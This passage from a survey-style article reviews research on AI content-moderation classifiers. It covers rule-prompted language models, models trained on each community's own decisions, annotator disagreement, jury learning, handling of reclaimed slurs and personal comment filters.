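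In simulations with eight fixed moderation policies, one round of corrections that used reasons and similar posts raised accuracy from 0.403 to 0.502, while fixing only the original mistake raised it to 0.428. Over repeated rounds, accuracy rose from 0.408 to 0.517 after the first round and 0.591 after the seventh, then levelled off. The remaining mistakes tended to involve posts near the boundary between acceptable and harmful.

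Sixteen students then wrote moderation instructions for a campus forum and a restaurant review site, using the tool for one and an ordinary prompt editor for the other. The model's decisions matched the students' own judgements better with the tool, scoring 0.69 versus 0.56 on a combined measure of precision and recall. Each student judged only 20 comments per site, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The ordinary editor lacked both the generated posts and the suggested instructions, so the study can't show which helped more.

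Editing a rule to fix one mistake can cause others. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes a language model that labelled diseases in medical texts. In a set of ten documents, one revision of the guidelines cut a common type of error from seven cases to one, but the revisions could also produce new errors. To look for such errors, moderators can run each proposed policy on the posts stored in a precedent library and review every decision that changes, even if the system never votes on cases or puts them in a prompt.

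Platforms also need to check that the model uses the new rule. When Majumdar and colleagues asked one open model to cite the rules behind its decisions on 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled, it never cited 50.3% of the 177 rules. Some of those rules may not have applied to any of the posts, but a new sentence in a long policy can go unused. Vague wording is another risk. Chakrabarti and colleagues point out that a rule against "offensive content about protected groups" lets a model apply a general meaning of "offensive" instead of the platform's.

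Some models barely adapt to a new policy. Llama Guard, a safety model that Meta trained on its own list of harms, scored 0.14 on random Bluesky posts when given that list and 0.24 when given Bluesky's full policy. The general model it was built from scored 0.44 with Bluesky's policy. Shieldstral, which Mistral designed to accept different policies, flagged 34% of the random posts, and only 7% of those flags were right.

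## Fitting a classifier to one community's moderation

On r/RoastMe, a Reddit community where people ask strangers to mock them, members welcome insults about someone's appearance. Most other communities would treat the same insult as uncivil, as Kachwala, Truong and colleagues point out in *PluRule* (2026). A classifier that sees only the text has to give the insult the same score in every community. If r/RoastMe's moderators remove 10% of such insults and another community's moderators remove 90%, a classifier trained on equal numbers from each will learn a score of about 0.5, which is wrong for both. Giving each community its own removal threshold solves only part of the problem, because no threshold can allow these insults on r/RoastMe and still remove threats that have the same score.

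Researchers have tried three main designs for serving communities with different standards.

| Design | What a community has to supply |
|---|---|
| A separate model for each community | Thousands of its own past decisions |
| One shared model with local input | Its written rules, and past decisions if it has them |
| A vote among models trained on other communities | Nothing, or a small sample for choosing the models |

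The voting design goes back at least to Crossmod, which Chandrasekharan and colleagues built in 2019. *Watch Your Language* (Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric, 2023) describes how Crossmod used moderation outcomes from other Reddit communities to suggest comments for moderators to review.

### How far written rules go

A shared model that takes a community's rules as input is attractive because the community can use it from its first day. Kumar and colleagues tested this approach with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model of the time, on 95 subreddits (Reddit communities). For each subreddit, they gave the model the community's description and rules and asked whether it would remove each of 1,000 comments, half of which moderators had removed.

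In the median subreddit, the model's accuracy was 64%, its precision 83% and its recall 40%. Accuracy ranged from 82% on r/movies to 39% on r/askscience, where experts answer scientific questions and the model flagged only 11% of the removed comments. Adding Reddit's site-wide rules or asking the model to reason step by step made little difference on the three subreddits where the researchers tried it. Switching from the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 to the June version lowered median recall from 63% to 40% and raised median precision from 75% to 83%, so a community could have had much laxer moderation without changing its rules.

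Precision would be far lower in ordinary use. Moderators typically remove only about 5% of Reddit comments, as Kim, Beniwal and colleagues note in *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025). At that removal rate, only about one in five flags from a model with the same error rates would be correct.

In another respect, the test was unfair to the model. The removals dated from 2016 and 2017, but the researchers collected the rules years later, so some removals may have followed rules the model never saw.

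Kachwala and colleagues reduced this problem in PluRule, a benchmark of 13,371 violations from 1,989 subreddits. They used only removals where a moderator had publicly explained which rule the comment broke, in words that closely matched a current rule. They paired each removed comment with one from the same discussion that moderators had not acted on. The model had to name the broken rule or answer that the comment broke none. A program that always answered that no rule was broken would be right 50% of the time.

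GPT-5.2, with its reasoning effort set high, was right 55.0% of the time when it saw only the comment and the rules. The surrounding discussion, the original post and labels showing who had written what raised this to 57.7%. Results depended heavily on the kind of rule:

| Kind of rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Civility | 69% |
| Self-promotion | 63% |
| Evidence for claims | 47% |
| Relevance | 44% |
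| Low-effort comments | 43% |

These figures understate how often the model would have made the right decision about removal. For example, a comment on r/santamonica accused someone of working for a hotel's owner. It broke a local rule against calling people paid shills, but GPT-5.2 chose the rule about respecting other members. The benchmark counts this as an error, though a moderator who followed the model's advice would still have removed the comment.

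For broad harms, a model may need no local data. Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, gave seven language models a one-sentence definition of rudeness from Bluesky's moderation service. The models agreed with the service on 84% to 91% of posts. Two of the researchers, labelling the posts independently, agreed with it on 83% to 92%. But about 40% of the test posts came from those Bluesky had labelled rude, so the results are weak evidence about precision on ordinary traffic. They do suggest that a community concerned only with open rudeness would gain little from training its own model.

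### Training on a community's own decisions

Moderators' past decisions contain information that the rules leave out. *SLM-Mod* (Zhan, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) trained a separate small language model for each of 15 large subreddits. Each model learned from 8,000 comments, half of which moderators had removed, and was tested on 2,000 others. Training adjusted only a small set of added weights, so a community could do it with little computing power. Each model's input also included the community's rules and the preceding comment.

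The best of the three small models was right 78% of the time on average. GPT-4o, a much larger model that had the rules but no local training, was right 66% of the time. The small model found 78% of the removed comments, and GPT-4o found 45%. In five subreddits, the researchers also showed the large models two or four randomly chosen past decisions. With these examples, GPT-4o reached about 76% on r/changemyview, while the locally trained models averaged 91%.

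In this test too, moderators had removed half of the comments. The next table uses the same error rates to estimate results for 10,000 ordinary comments, of which moderators would remove 500.

| | Removable comments found | Other comments flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locally trained model | 390 | 2,090 | 16% |
| GPT-4o with the rules | 220 | 1,250 | 15% |

A locally trained model would find many more violations at about the same precision, but moderators would have to read nearly 2,500 flagged comments to confirm 390. Zhan and colleagues suggest using small local models to flag comments for review and large general ones to remove comments automatically, because the large ones flagged fewer harmless comments. At the default settings, though, about 85% of GPT-4o's removals would be wrong. Either model would need a much higher threshold before it could safely remove comments without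 human review.

Some apparent false positives were violations that moderators had missed. Members of r/changemyview award a "delta" to someone who changes their mind, and the rules forbid misusing it. The local models flagged several comments that demanded or joked about deltas. Moderators had left these up but had removed nearly identical ones in the training data, and the researchers judged the models to be right. The models did make real errors, such as flagging short comments too readily, including one that read "Very succinctly stated".

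Kim and colleagues compared local and pooled training more directly. They trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, on each subreddit's decisions separately and then on decisions from 60 subreddits together. The table gives average scores across 97 subreddits on a combined measure of precision and recall.

| Model | What it had to go on | Score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | The community's own decisions | 0.81 |
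| BERT | Decisions from 60 communities, unlabelled by community | 0.73 |
| ChatGPT | The community's name | 0.70 |
| ChatGPT | The community's rules | 0.68 |
| ChatGPT | Neither | 0.56 |

Giving ChatGPT a community's name helped about as much as giving it the rules, presumably because the model had learned about these large subreddits from its training data. A new or obscure community would not get that benefit. The prompts also differed in wording, so the small gap between the name and rules scores means little. The model trained on local decisions had its largest advantage over ChatGPT where a community's standards were unusual. On r/fantasyfootball, the locally trained model scored 0.82 and ChatGPT with the rules scored 0.48.

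### What the local model has learned

To find out what these classifiers respond to, Kim and colleagues trained a second type of model on comments split into two parts. The model scores each part separately and is trained so that the sum of the two scores predicts whether moderators removed the whole comment. This let the researchers give it a single word or phrase and get the probability of removal. They did this for thousands of phrases in 60 subreddits and compared the results.

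This revealed criteria that the rules did not spell out. In r/politics, the word "Russian" scored 0.96, compared with an average of 0.56 across communities, because members used it to accuse each other of being Russian agents. In r/fantasyfootball, phrases such as "should I use" scored highly. People use such phrases to ask for advice about their players, and the rules forbid separate threads about a member's own team. In r/Games, names of games and companies scored highly. When the researchers read the comments, they found that moderators had often removed criticism of game companies, which would be hard to predict from a rule against low-quality comments.

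A phrase may score high only because it tends to appear in comments that moderators removed for another reason. The clearest example is the word "mod", short for moderator. Kim and colleagues had language models write 50 comments that mentioned moderators without criticising them, and 16 of the 60 classifiers flagged all 50.

The removal records partly explain this. In 16% of the subreddits, moderators had removed more than 90% of the comments in the dataset that contained "mod". But removed comments made up half of the dataset, compared with about 5% of ordinary traffic. Adjusting for that difference lowers the 90% to about 32%, so moderators in those communities may well have left up most comments that mentioned them, while the classifiers learned to treat any mention as a violation. Training on a balanced sample without correcting the scores afterwards exaggerates patterns like this one.

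### Borrowing from other communities

Few communities have thousands of recorded removals. Zhan and colleagues tested whether a community without them could use a model trained on another community. On r/movies, models trained on r/aww (pictures of cute animals) and r/nba (basketball) were right 80% of the time. On r/IAmA, where people answer questions about their lives, a model from r/politics was right 75% of the time. On r/askscience, the best model from another community (r/science or r/history) was right only 65% of the time, still well above the best general model.

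Good matches between communities are hard to predict, even from the similarity of their topics or rules. The researchers calculated the correlation between similarity and results for each of the 15 subreddits and each of the three small models, giving 45 correlations for topic and 45 for rules. Two in each set were statistically significant, which is about what chance alone would produce. A community therefore has to test the candidates on its own past decisions. With 300 decisions, the margin of error on each model's accuracy would be about five percentage points, which is small enough to rule out the bad matches but too large to rank the good ones.

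Combining several models makes the choice less important. Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *MoMoE*, trained one model on each of seven subreddits and had them vote on comments from 30 others. For each comment, the system estimates how closely it resembles the material from each of the seven and gives the models weights that add up to 1. One version removes the comment if

Σ (weight of model × its vote) > 0.5,

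where a vote to remove counts as 1 and a vote to keep as 0. If the r/politics model has a weight of 0.4, the r/science model 0.35 and the r/anime model 0.25, and only the first two vote to remove, the total is 0.75 and the comment comes down. Another version picks the models with the highest weights and takes a simple majority.

The best combination of models scored 0.72 on a measure of precision and recall, compared with 0.66 for a single model trained on all seven communities' data and 0.52 for GPT-4o. Simple majority votes beat weighted votes, and results generally improved as more models were added. The weights have no effect when all seven models vote equally, so most of the gain seems to have come from combining independent predictions rather than from finding the most similar community.

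Scores varied widely around the average. In one version of the system, they ranged from 0.45 on r/hillaryclinton to 0.78 on r/Overwatch, a gaming community. Goyal and colleagues also trained five models on kinds of violation, such as incivility and spam, instead of on communities. Their best overall score was lower (0.67), but scores varied much less between communities, from 0.58 to 0.69 in the version the researchers examined most closely. The steadier system may be safer for a new community that can't yet check its results. The study did not train local models for the 30 communities, so it can't show how much accuracy they lost by using borrowed models.

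A shared model can also learn the general skill of matching comments to rules. *Asking For It* (Samory, Pamfile and colleagues, 2025) trained small models on about 50,000 Reddit comments and 40,000 from Lemmy, a network of volunteer-run forums that publishes its moderation logs. Each model reads a comment together with the community's full list of rules and picks the rule that applies. The models did worse in communities missing from the training data, but they still did better there than earlier methods. Lemmy's logs are especially useful because the researchers could recover the rules in force when a moderator removed each comment.

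### How many local decisions a community needs

None of these studies varied the number of local decisions to see where the benefit levels off, so nobody can give a firm minimum. The successful local models had a lot of data. Zhan and colleagues used 8,000 decisions for each community, and Kim and colleagues used between 2,600 and 248,000, with a median of about 18,000.

Many communities cannot collect that many examples. A set of 8,000 comments, half removed and half approved, requires 4,000 removals. If moderators remove 5% of comments, the community needs 80,000 comments to get there. At 200 comments a day, that takes more than a year, and the rules may change in the meantime.

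A community probably needs fewer past decisions if it shows them to a shared model. Mazzoni and Failla gave Jev five similar past decisions in Reddit communities drawn from PluRule. In the six large communities, the share of violations for which Jev named the right rule rose from 37% to 62%, while it recognised acceptable comments about as often as before. Each of those communities had between 687 and 1,583 recorded violations. A community with 200 comments a day and a 5% removal rate would reach 687 in about ten weeks.

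Accuracy rose by only 5 points in the wider set, compared with 12 in the large communities, partly because many communities had no past decisions to retrieve. Of PluRule's 1,989 subreddits, 1,128 have only one recorded violation, which the benchmark reserves for testing. These subreddits account for about 40% of the test. If retrieval made no difference there, the average gain in the other communities would have been nearly 9 points, even though some of them had only one or two violations on record. This is only an estimate, but it suggests that a community should start storing its decisions well before it has enough to train a model.

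More data does not help if the reasons for removal aren't in the text. On r/AskReddit, the small models averaged only 60% after training on 8,000 local decisions. For two of the three types of small model, models from ten other communities did better on r/AskReddit than its own. Its moderators may have been inconsistent, or they may have relied on information the models didn't have, such as an author's history. Before adopting a local model, a community should compare it with a borrowed one.

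Communities also differ in what they want to encourage. In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to recognise the comments that 15 subreddits valued most. With a plain prompt, the models missed more than 80% of them. The researchers conclude that the models need training on each community's own data. A classifier meant to avoid flagging a community's best comments may therefore need examples of them from that community, as well as examples of violations.

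### Tools on Twitch and Reddit

By 2017, the live-streaming service Twitch let moderators' decisions change its filter automatically. Its AutoMod tool holds chat messages that seem to break a channel's rules until a moderator approves or denies them. *AutoMod 2.0* (Petrocelli, 2017) explains how the tool learned exceptions, using the example of a filter that wrongly holds messages containing "Carl Sagan". When a moderator approves one, AutoMod allows the term for an hour. After that, it holds the next message containing the term, and a second approval allows the term for a day. Further approvals allow it for seven days, then permanently. If a moderator denies a message at any stage, the term returns to the first stage. AutoMod builds its list of blocked terms on the same schedule.

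A permanent exception therefore takes four approvals spread over at least eight days, so careless approvals in a single evening can't create one. This simple protection against wrong corrections needs no training data. But all four approvals can come from the same moderator. While the exception is in force, AutoMod also stops holding messages because of that term, so moderators have fewer chances to notice a mistake. Like any keyword rule, the exception can't distinguish a friendly greeting from an insult when both contain the same slur.

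Reddit's harassment filter, by contrast, is a shared model that Reddit trained partly on moderators' actions, so it reflects a mixture of many communities' standards. It is useful to a community with ordinary views about harassment but much less useful to one like r/RoastMe.

In August 2026 Reddit announced Rules Hub, which uses a language model to enforce written rules. Moderators choose which rules it enforces and whether it sends a suspect post to the review queue, filters it or removes it. They can preview the effect and read logs afterwards, according to Reddit's announcement, quoted by Social Media Today. Android Authority reports that the preview runs on older posts and that moderators from more than 700 communities had tested the system. It opened first to new subreddits, with a wider release due later in 2026. Rules Hub and other tools will eventually take over enforcement from Automod,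 Reddit's older keyword-based system, according to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026).

The PluRule results suggest that Rules Hub will do better with rules about civility than with rules about effort or relevance, although Reddit's model may be better than those in the benchmark. This makes the preview valuable, because a moderator who sees that a "no low-effort comments" rule would have caught dozens of good posts can rewrite the rule or send its matches to the queue instead of removing them. New subreddits got the tool first, but they have the fewest old posts to test rules on.

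Neither Twitch nor Reddit appears to have published the precision or recall of these tools. Petrocelli does not report how often the learned terms were right, and the number of communities in a trial is not evidence of accuracy. An average would be of limited use to moderators, because accuracy in Kumar and colleagues' test ranged from 39% to 82% under a single method. They would need figures for communities like their own, broken down by type of rule.

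### Inconsistency, favouritism and local legitimacy

A model fitted to past removals learns how moderators behaved, which may differ from what their rules require or what they would defend in public. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge in the MoMoE study that such labels can reflect moderators' biases and fatigue.

Inconsistency and favouritism have different effects. If moderators remove some borderline jokes and leave up others for no particular reason, the model learns to give such jokes a middling score. The inconsistency limits how accurate the model can appear, because no model can predict a random decision, but it does not bias its scores in one direction. If anything, the model will treat similar posts more evenly than the moderators did.

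Whether a classifier learns moderators' favouritism depends on its input. Suppose moderators remove insults from newcomers but tolerate the same insults from their friends. A model given only the text will score the same insult identically whoever wrote it. If the input includes the author's name or time in the community, the model can learn the favouritism exactly. It can also learn it indirectly from the text if the friends share a vocabulary or a set of opinions. The removals of criticism in r/Games show that a text-only model can learn a preference about opinions. Zhan and colleagues warn that moderators could also deliberately train a model to silence particular users or groups.

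Defenders of local models can reply that a community is entitled to its own standards, and that a rule which looks arbitrary from outside may be legitimate because its members accept it. People who join r/RoastMe know what they will find there, and those who dislike it can leave. Kachwala and colleagues add that central rules favour mainstream norms and lead platforms to remove more content from marginalised groups.

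This is a good argument for local rules but a weaker one for learning from every past removal. A few moderators made those removals, often without explanation, and members may never have known about them, let alone agreed. Individual moderators also disagree with their team's majority on a noticeable share of posts, so some removals do not reflect even the moderators' shared standard.

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that community moderation gets its legitimacy from its procedures. Moderators discuss hard cases, members can appeal, and the rules change as the community does. The researchers worry that volunteers who hand enforcement to a language model will lose the knowledge they gain from applying the rules, and may reword those rules to suit the model or keep their instructions secret so that people can't evade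 them. The paper has no data on how often these things happen. The concern applies even more strongly to a model trained on removals, because its standard exists only as weights, while members can at least argue about a written instruction if they are allowed to see it.

Kim and colleagues' method partly remedies this by turning those weights back into phrases that people can discuss. Before a community adopts a local model, its moderators could review the phrases that the model penalizes much more than other communities' models do. They might endorse the strictness about "Russian" in r/politics and reject a ban on every mention of moderators. For each pattern they reject, they could relabel the removals they no longer defend, add approved comments that contain the same phrase, and retrain the model. A list of phrases won't expose a bias that depends on context, such as leniency toward sarcasm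 from one political side. To check for such biases, the community could ask members outside the moderation team to judge a sample of removed and approved comments without seeing the commenters' names or the original decisions.

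## Choosing whose judgement the classifier learns

A community that trains its own classifier still has to decide what it should learn when reviewers disagree. Suppose ten people review a joke about a religious minority. Seven, all from outside the minority, call it harmless. The other three, who belong to the minority, call it harmful. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual procedure, which is to store the majority's answer as the correct label. The classifier then learns to label this joke and others like it as harmless.

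The stored label doesn't show that anyone disagreed. The platform could store the share of reviewers who called the joke harmful, which is 0.3, but a post that three unusually strict reviewers objected to would also get 0.3. To distinguish the two posts, the platform has to keep each reviewer's label and some information about who that reviewer is.

### What a majority vote hides

A classifier trained on majority labels can look much better than it is if it is also tested on them. Gordon and colleagues cite a toxicity classifier that scored 0.95 on a ranking measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Its score fell to 0.73 when the test accounted for minority labels.

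*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes three ways to train a classifier on disputed posts: with the majority label, the share of annotators who chose each label, or each annotator's labels separately. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) tried all three on HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts, each labelled by three crowdworkers as hate speech, offensive or normal. The last column of the table covers posts where annotators split between "hate speech" and "offensive".

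| Model trained on | Accuracy, unanimous posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Average confidence when wrong on hate/offensive splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.71 |
| Shares of annotators | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.65 |
| Each annotator's labels | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.50 |

All three models did much worse on disputed posts, but the test is unfair to the third model. It treats the majority label as correct even when the vote was two to one, so a model is marked wrong for predicting the minority's view. The researchers also averaged the third model's predictions for all the annotators, which hides minority views again. The third model's lower confidence is still useful, because a platform that sends uncertain posts to people would catch more of its mistakes than of the first model's.

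The annotators disagreed on nearly half of the training posts. Among the disputed test posts, 43% were splits between "hate speech" and "offensive". Most of these splits probably came from disagreement about how bad the same words were, rather than from carelessness. The annotators had also highlighted the words behind their decisions, and in 73% of the pairs who chose different labels, at least 30% of the words that either person highlighted were highlighted by both.

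### Do classifiers inherit their annotators' norms?

In *Like trainer, like bot?*, Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017) tested whether a classifier takes on the standards of the people who label its training data. They used Wikipedia comments, each rated for toxicity by ten crowdworkers. They trained ten classifiers on men's ratings, ten on women's and ten on a balanced mixture, then tested all of them on each group's ratings of other comments.

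The classifiers trained on men's ratings found 46% of the comments that men considered toxic and 42% of those that women did. For the classifiers trained on women's ratings, the figures were 47% and 43%. In this experiment, switching the group that supplied the training labels changed recall by only one percentage point, while switching the group that supplied the test labels changed it by four.

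Both kinds of classifier matched women's judgements slightly less well than men's, perhaps because women agreed less with each other, which makes their average rating harder to predict. Binns and colleagues' figures show that the classifiers passed harmless comments at similar rates for both groups but differed in how often they missed offensive ones. Their paper instead says the classifiers were more likely to flag comments that women found harmless. Gender may also be a poor guide to what people find offensive. The researchers chose it mainly because it gave them large, balanced samples.

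They also argue that no classifier can be neutral, and their argument doesn't depend on the small differences they measured. Any set of labels reflects somebody's view of what is acceptable, and a classifier trained on them keeps applying that view after people have changed their minds.

Gordon and colleagues later found larger differences between groups. They measured how far a standard classifier's score was from each person's rating on a scale from 0 to 4. The average error was 0.83 for Asian annotators and 1.12 for Black annotators.

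### Jury learning

Gordon and colleagues' solution was to let the operator decide openly whose judgement counts. Their method, jury learning, first predicts how every annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment, much as a film service predicts a viewer's ratings. The model combines the comment's text with what it has learned about the annotator and the groups they belong to. Gordon and colleagues trained it on 107,620 comments rated by 17,280 people, the same comments that Koshy and colleagues later used to simulate panels of moderators.

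The operator then decides who fills the jury's seats, usually 12. For a parents' forum, the jury might be half women and include eight parents, according to Stanford HAI's *Who Decides?* (2022). The operator can also change the make-up by topic, so that more women judge comments that may be misogynistic.

Finally, the system draws 100 juries that fit the description. It averages the predicted ratings within each jury and takes the median of the 100 averages as the verdict. An average of 1 or more counts as toxic. Using the median keeps a few badly predicted jurors from deciding the outcome. The system also reports how many juries reached each verdict, so the operator can see whether the result depended on which people it drew.

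Suppose members of the minority would rate the joke 3 and everyone else would rate it 0. If the minority has three of the 12 seats, the average is 0.75 and the verdict is "harmless". If it has six seats, the average is 1.5 and the verdict is "toxic". Each person's predicted rating is the same in both cases, so the operator's choice of jury determines the verdict. The system can also calculate the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict.

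In tests on new comments, jury learning predicted individual ratings with an average error of 0.61, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. A version given only each person's group memberships had an error of 0.81, so people's past ratings were much more informative than their race, gender or politics. The error for Black annotators fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

The researchers then asked 18 moderators, most of them from the chat platform Discord, to design juries for an imaginary social network, and were able to analyse 16 of the juries. About 74% of the original annotators were white, and the moderators gave non-white people 2.9 times as much representation on their juries as they had in the dataset. On average, the juries' verdicts differed from a standard classifier's decisions on 14% of comments. Two randomly chosen annotators disagreed about those comments 46% of the time, compared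 with 37% for the rest.

A changed decision isn't necessarily a better one, and some of the 14% may have changed for reasons other than who was on the jury. Even when the jury consisted of the same ten people who had rated a comment, jury learning predicted their average rating better than the standard classifier did, with an error of 0.27 compared with 0.41. The two systems would therefore have disagreed on some comments whatever jury the moderators chose. Comparing the moderators' juries with one that matched the original annotators would have isolated the effect of the jury's make-up.

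More recent evidence raises doubts about the first step. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, used 46 datasets to test 15 algorithms that predict individual people's ratings. The algorithms did worse for people who often disagreed with others. The number of ratings a person had given made no significant difference, so collecting more ratings from dissenters may not solve the problem. The study did not test jury learning, and some people disagree only because they answer carelessly, which no model can predict. Still, an operator who gives dissenters more seats may be relying on the system's least accurate predictions.

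The method can also be misused. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that an operator who chooses racist jurors will get a racist classifier, and that a platform could blame the jury for decisions that are the platform's own responsibility. They recommend that platforms publish the make-up of their juries.

### Reclaimed slurs and the limits of prompting

If the classifier is a language model that reads the policy, writing a minority's judgement into the prompt seems to be an easier way to include it. *Policy Over Purpose*, an audit from November 2026, tested this on slurs that members of the targeted groups also use among themselves. It used 100 posts for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (an anti-gay slur) and the b-word. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each post's use of the slur was reclaimed, such as to express pride or friendship, or derogatory.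 The audit treated the majority's answer as correct, so even it set aside some community members' views.

The researchers tested four general-purpose language models, four moderation systems and Perspective. The language models and moderation systems agreed with the annotators little better than chance, and sometimes worse, with kappa ranging from −0.10 to 0.30 across all three slurs. The models did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word, where almost every kappa was negative and the highest was 0.04. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so always answering "reclaimed" would have been more accurate than nearly all the systems. WildGuard, which its developers built mainly to screen requests to chatbots, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful.

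The researchers then added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompts. For ShieldGemma, they instead added a statement to the policy that reclaimed language was not a violation.

| System | Effect of the added text |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Gemma 2, OpenAI's Omni-Moderation | Decisions moved closer to the annotators' |
| ShieldGemma | Decisions moved closer, mainly because it flagged less |
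| Llama 3, WildChat | Decisions moved further away |
| Llama Guard 3, WildGuard | None, because their output did not vary with the prompt |

ShieldGemma made the largest gain, rising from 0.45 to 0.64 on a combined measure of precision and recall for reclaimed posts. Its harm scores fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so it became more likely to miss real abuse. The researchers say it got no better at telling the two apart. The larger fall for reclaimed posts suggests that it may have improved slightly, but a higher threshold would have achieved much of the gain.

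The added definitions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. Words from the prompt, such as "camaraderie", began to appear in the explanations, and terms from the "reclaimed" definition appeared even when a model had judged a post derogatory. Before the change, the models gave different kinds of reasons for different slurs, such as affection for the b-word, but afterwards the reasons for all three slurs sounded much the same. An explanation that repeats the policy is therefore not evidence to a moderator that the model applied it.

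Some of the disagreement may come from differences in the questions rather than from the models. The annotators answered on the assumption that the author belonged to the group, but only the longer prompt included that assumption. Part of the improvement may come from adding it rather than from the definitions. The general-purpose models also date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better. But even a better model can't determine from a short greeting whether its author belongs to the group, and platforms often don't have that information either.

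### Classifiers for one person

If people can't agree on a standard, each of them could have a separate classifier. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways for people who can't program to build one. The 37 participants, most of them undergraduates, first decided whether to keep or remove each of 100 YouTube comments about gun control, and each person's answers were used to test their own classifier. On half of the comments, no more than 75% of the participants gave the same answer, so a single filter would have made decisions that many of them disagreed with.

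Each participant then spent 15 minutes on each of three methods: labelling examples for a simple classifier, writing keyword rules, and describing unwanted comments to GPT-4 in ordinary language. The table compares the keyword and GPT-4 filters with those that people built by labelling.

| | Labelling examples | Writing rules | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | baseline | +9.7 points | +7.4 points (not significant) |
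| Recall | baseline | −2.7 points (not significant) | +20.5 points |
| Comments read, on average | 133 | 127 | 53 |

Prompting found far more of the comments people wanted to remove than labelling did, and people had to read fewer unpleasant comments. But the prompted filters nearly reached their best performance after about five minutes, and people struggled to make them more precise. One participant couldn't get GPT-4 to distinguish threats from other uses of "shoot" or "kill". The comparison favoured prompting because the prompted filters used a much more capable model than the labelling method did. A stronger model might have learned more from the same labels.

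Participants did not clearly prefer prompting, even though it produced better results. They found labelling easiest when they could recognise an unwanted comment but not describe it, rules easiest for avoiding a particular topic or event, and prompting easiest for broad preferences they could put into words.

Wang, Yurechko and Zhang (2025) built Promptimizer to make prompts easier to improve. It starts with a short description of unwanted comments and 20 comments the user has labelled. When choosing comments to label, it favours those on which the language model gives different answers when asked repeatedly, since the description is probably unclear about them. The user can then pick one of the filter's mistakes and either explain what went wrong or choose from a list of common types of mistake. The software suggests small changes to the prompt, and the user decides which to accept.

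Sixteen students tested Promptimizer in sessions averaging 93 minutes, including an interview and time to label 200 comments. Half built filters for political hate speech and half for comments about food culture, so only half of the test concerned harmful content. The researchers compared Promptimizer with software that rewrote the same instructions automatically.

| Filter | Precision | Recall |
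|---|---|---|
| Promptimizer, at the start | 0.711 | 0.507 |
| Promptimizer, after three rounds | 0.717 | 0.599 |
| Automatic rewriting, after three rounds | 0.732 | 0.598 |

Promptimizer's filters caught more after three rounds of changes, but still missed about 40% of the comments people wanted to catch and were no better than the automatic ones. All 16 participants preferred Promptimizer anyway, mostly because it gave them control. They also believed it had improved their filters more. So people's satisfaction with a personal filter is weak evidence of its accuracy.

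In a field study, ten YouTube creators used a version of Promptimizer for three weeks, spending about three hours each. They made 41 filters, 23 for moderation and 18 for finding comments they wanted to read, such as ideas for videos. This count is weak evidence of demand, because the study required each creator to make at least one new filter a week, or 30 in total. Six of the ten wanted to keep using the tool. The researchers did not measure precision or recall in the field, but creators noticed mistakes caused by missing context. For instance, one creator's filter for personal attacks caught insults two commenters aimed at each other.

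### Who should set the standard

When a platform has one standard for everyone, people know what to expect, similar posts get similar treatment, and a threat comes down for all users at once. But if majority votes set the standard, the same people can lose every time. The three reviewers who objected to the joke would also be outvoted on every other joke that divides opinion in the same way. A written policy may reduce this problem, but people still have to interpret it.

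If the people a post targets set the standard, other reviewers could not outvote them. They may also know things that other reviewers don't, such as that a joke repeats an old slander. But members of a group disagree with each other, as the annotators of the reclaimed slurs did, so someone has to decide who speaks for the group and can influence the result through that choice. Muhumuza and colleagues also warn that asking people to read abuse aimed at their own community exposes them to psychological harm, and they call for fair pay, voluntary participation and mental-health support. Jury learning reduces this burden by reusing ratings people have already given, but it risks predicting dissenters' views badly.

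*Crowdsourcing the curation of the training set for harmful content classifiers* (2025), published on the OECD's AI policy site, discusses another proposal, which is to let the public decide what goes into the training data. The case for this is strongest with borderline posts, which platforms leave up but may add a warning to or show to fewer people. A company has no special authority to decide which opinions belong in that category, and a public process would at least let outsiders see and challenge the labels. However, volunteers may not resemble the people affected by the decisions, and an organised group could join in large numbers to change the labels. Even if the volunteers were representative, a majority could outvote those who find a post harmful.

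Personal filters make that vote unnecessary, because the three reviewers can hide such jokes while the other seven keep reading them. People can also choose which kind of mistake they would rather their filter make. One participant in the 2024 study preferred seeing some "crazy" comments to ending up in an echo chamber, while another would rather lose a few good posts than see one bad one.

But a personal filter hides harm from its user without removing it. If someone posts a woman's home address and urges others to go there, her filter may hide the post from her, but everyone else can still read it and act on it. She may even be less safe, because she can't report a threat she hasn't seen. The YouTube creators could use their filters to delete comments for all viewers, but ordinary readers don't have that power.

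Personal filters are therefore a reasonable way to deal with sarcasm and ordinary rudeness, where most of the harm is in reading the post. Threats and exposed addresses need a common standard and should be removed for everyone. The joke about the minority is a harder case. If it only upsets the people it mocks, a filter solves most of the problem. But if it also encourages other readers to despise them, hiding it from the three people who objected doesn't prevent that harm.

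## Posts nobody reviewed and the bias they cause

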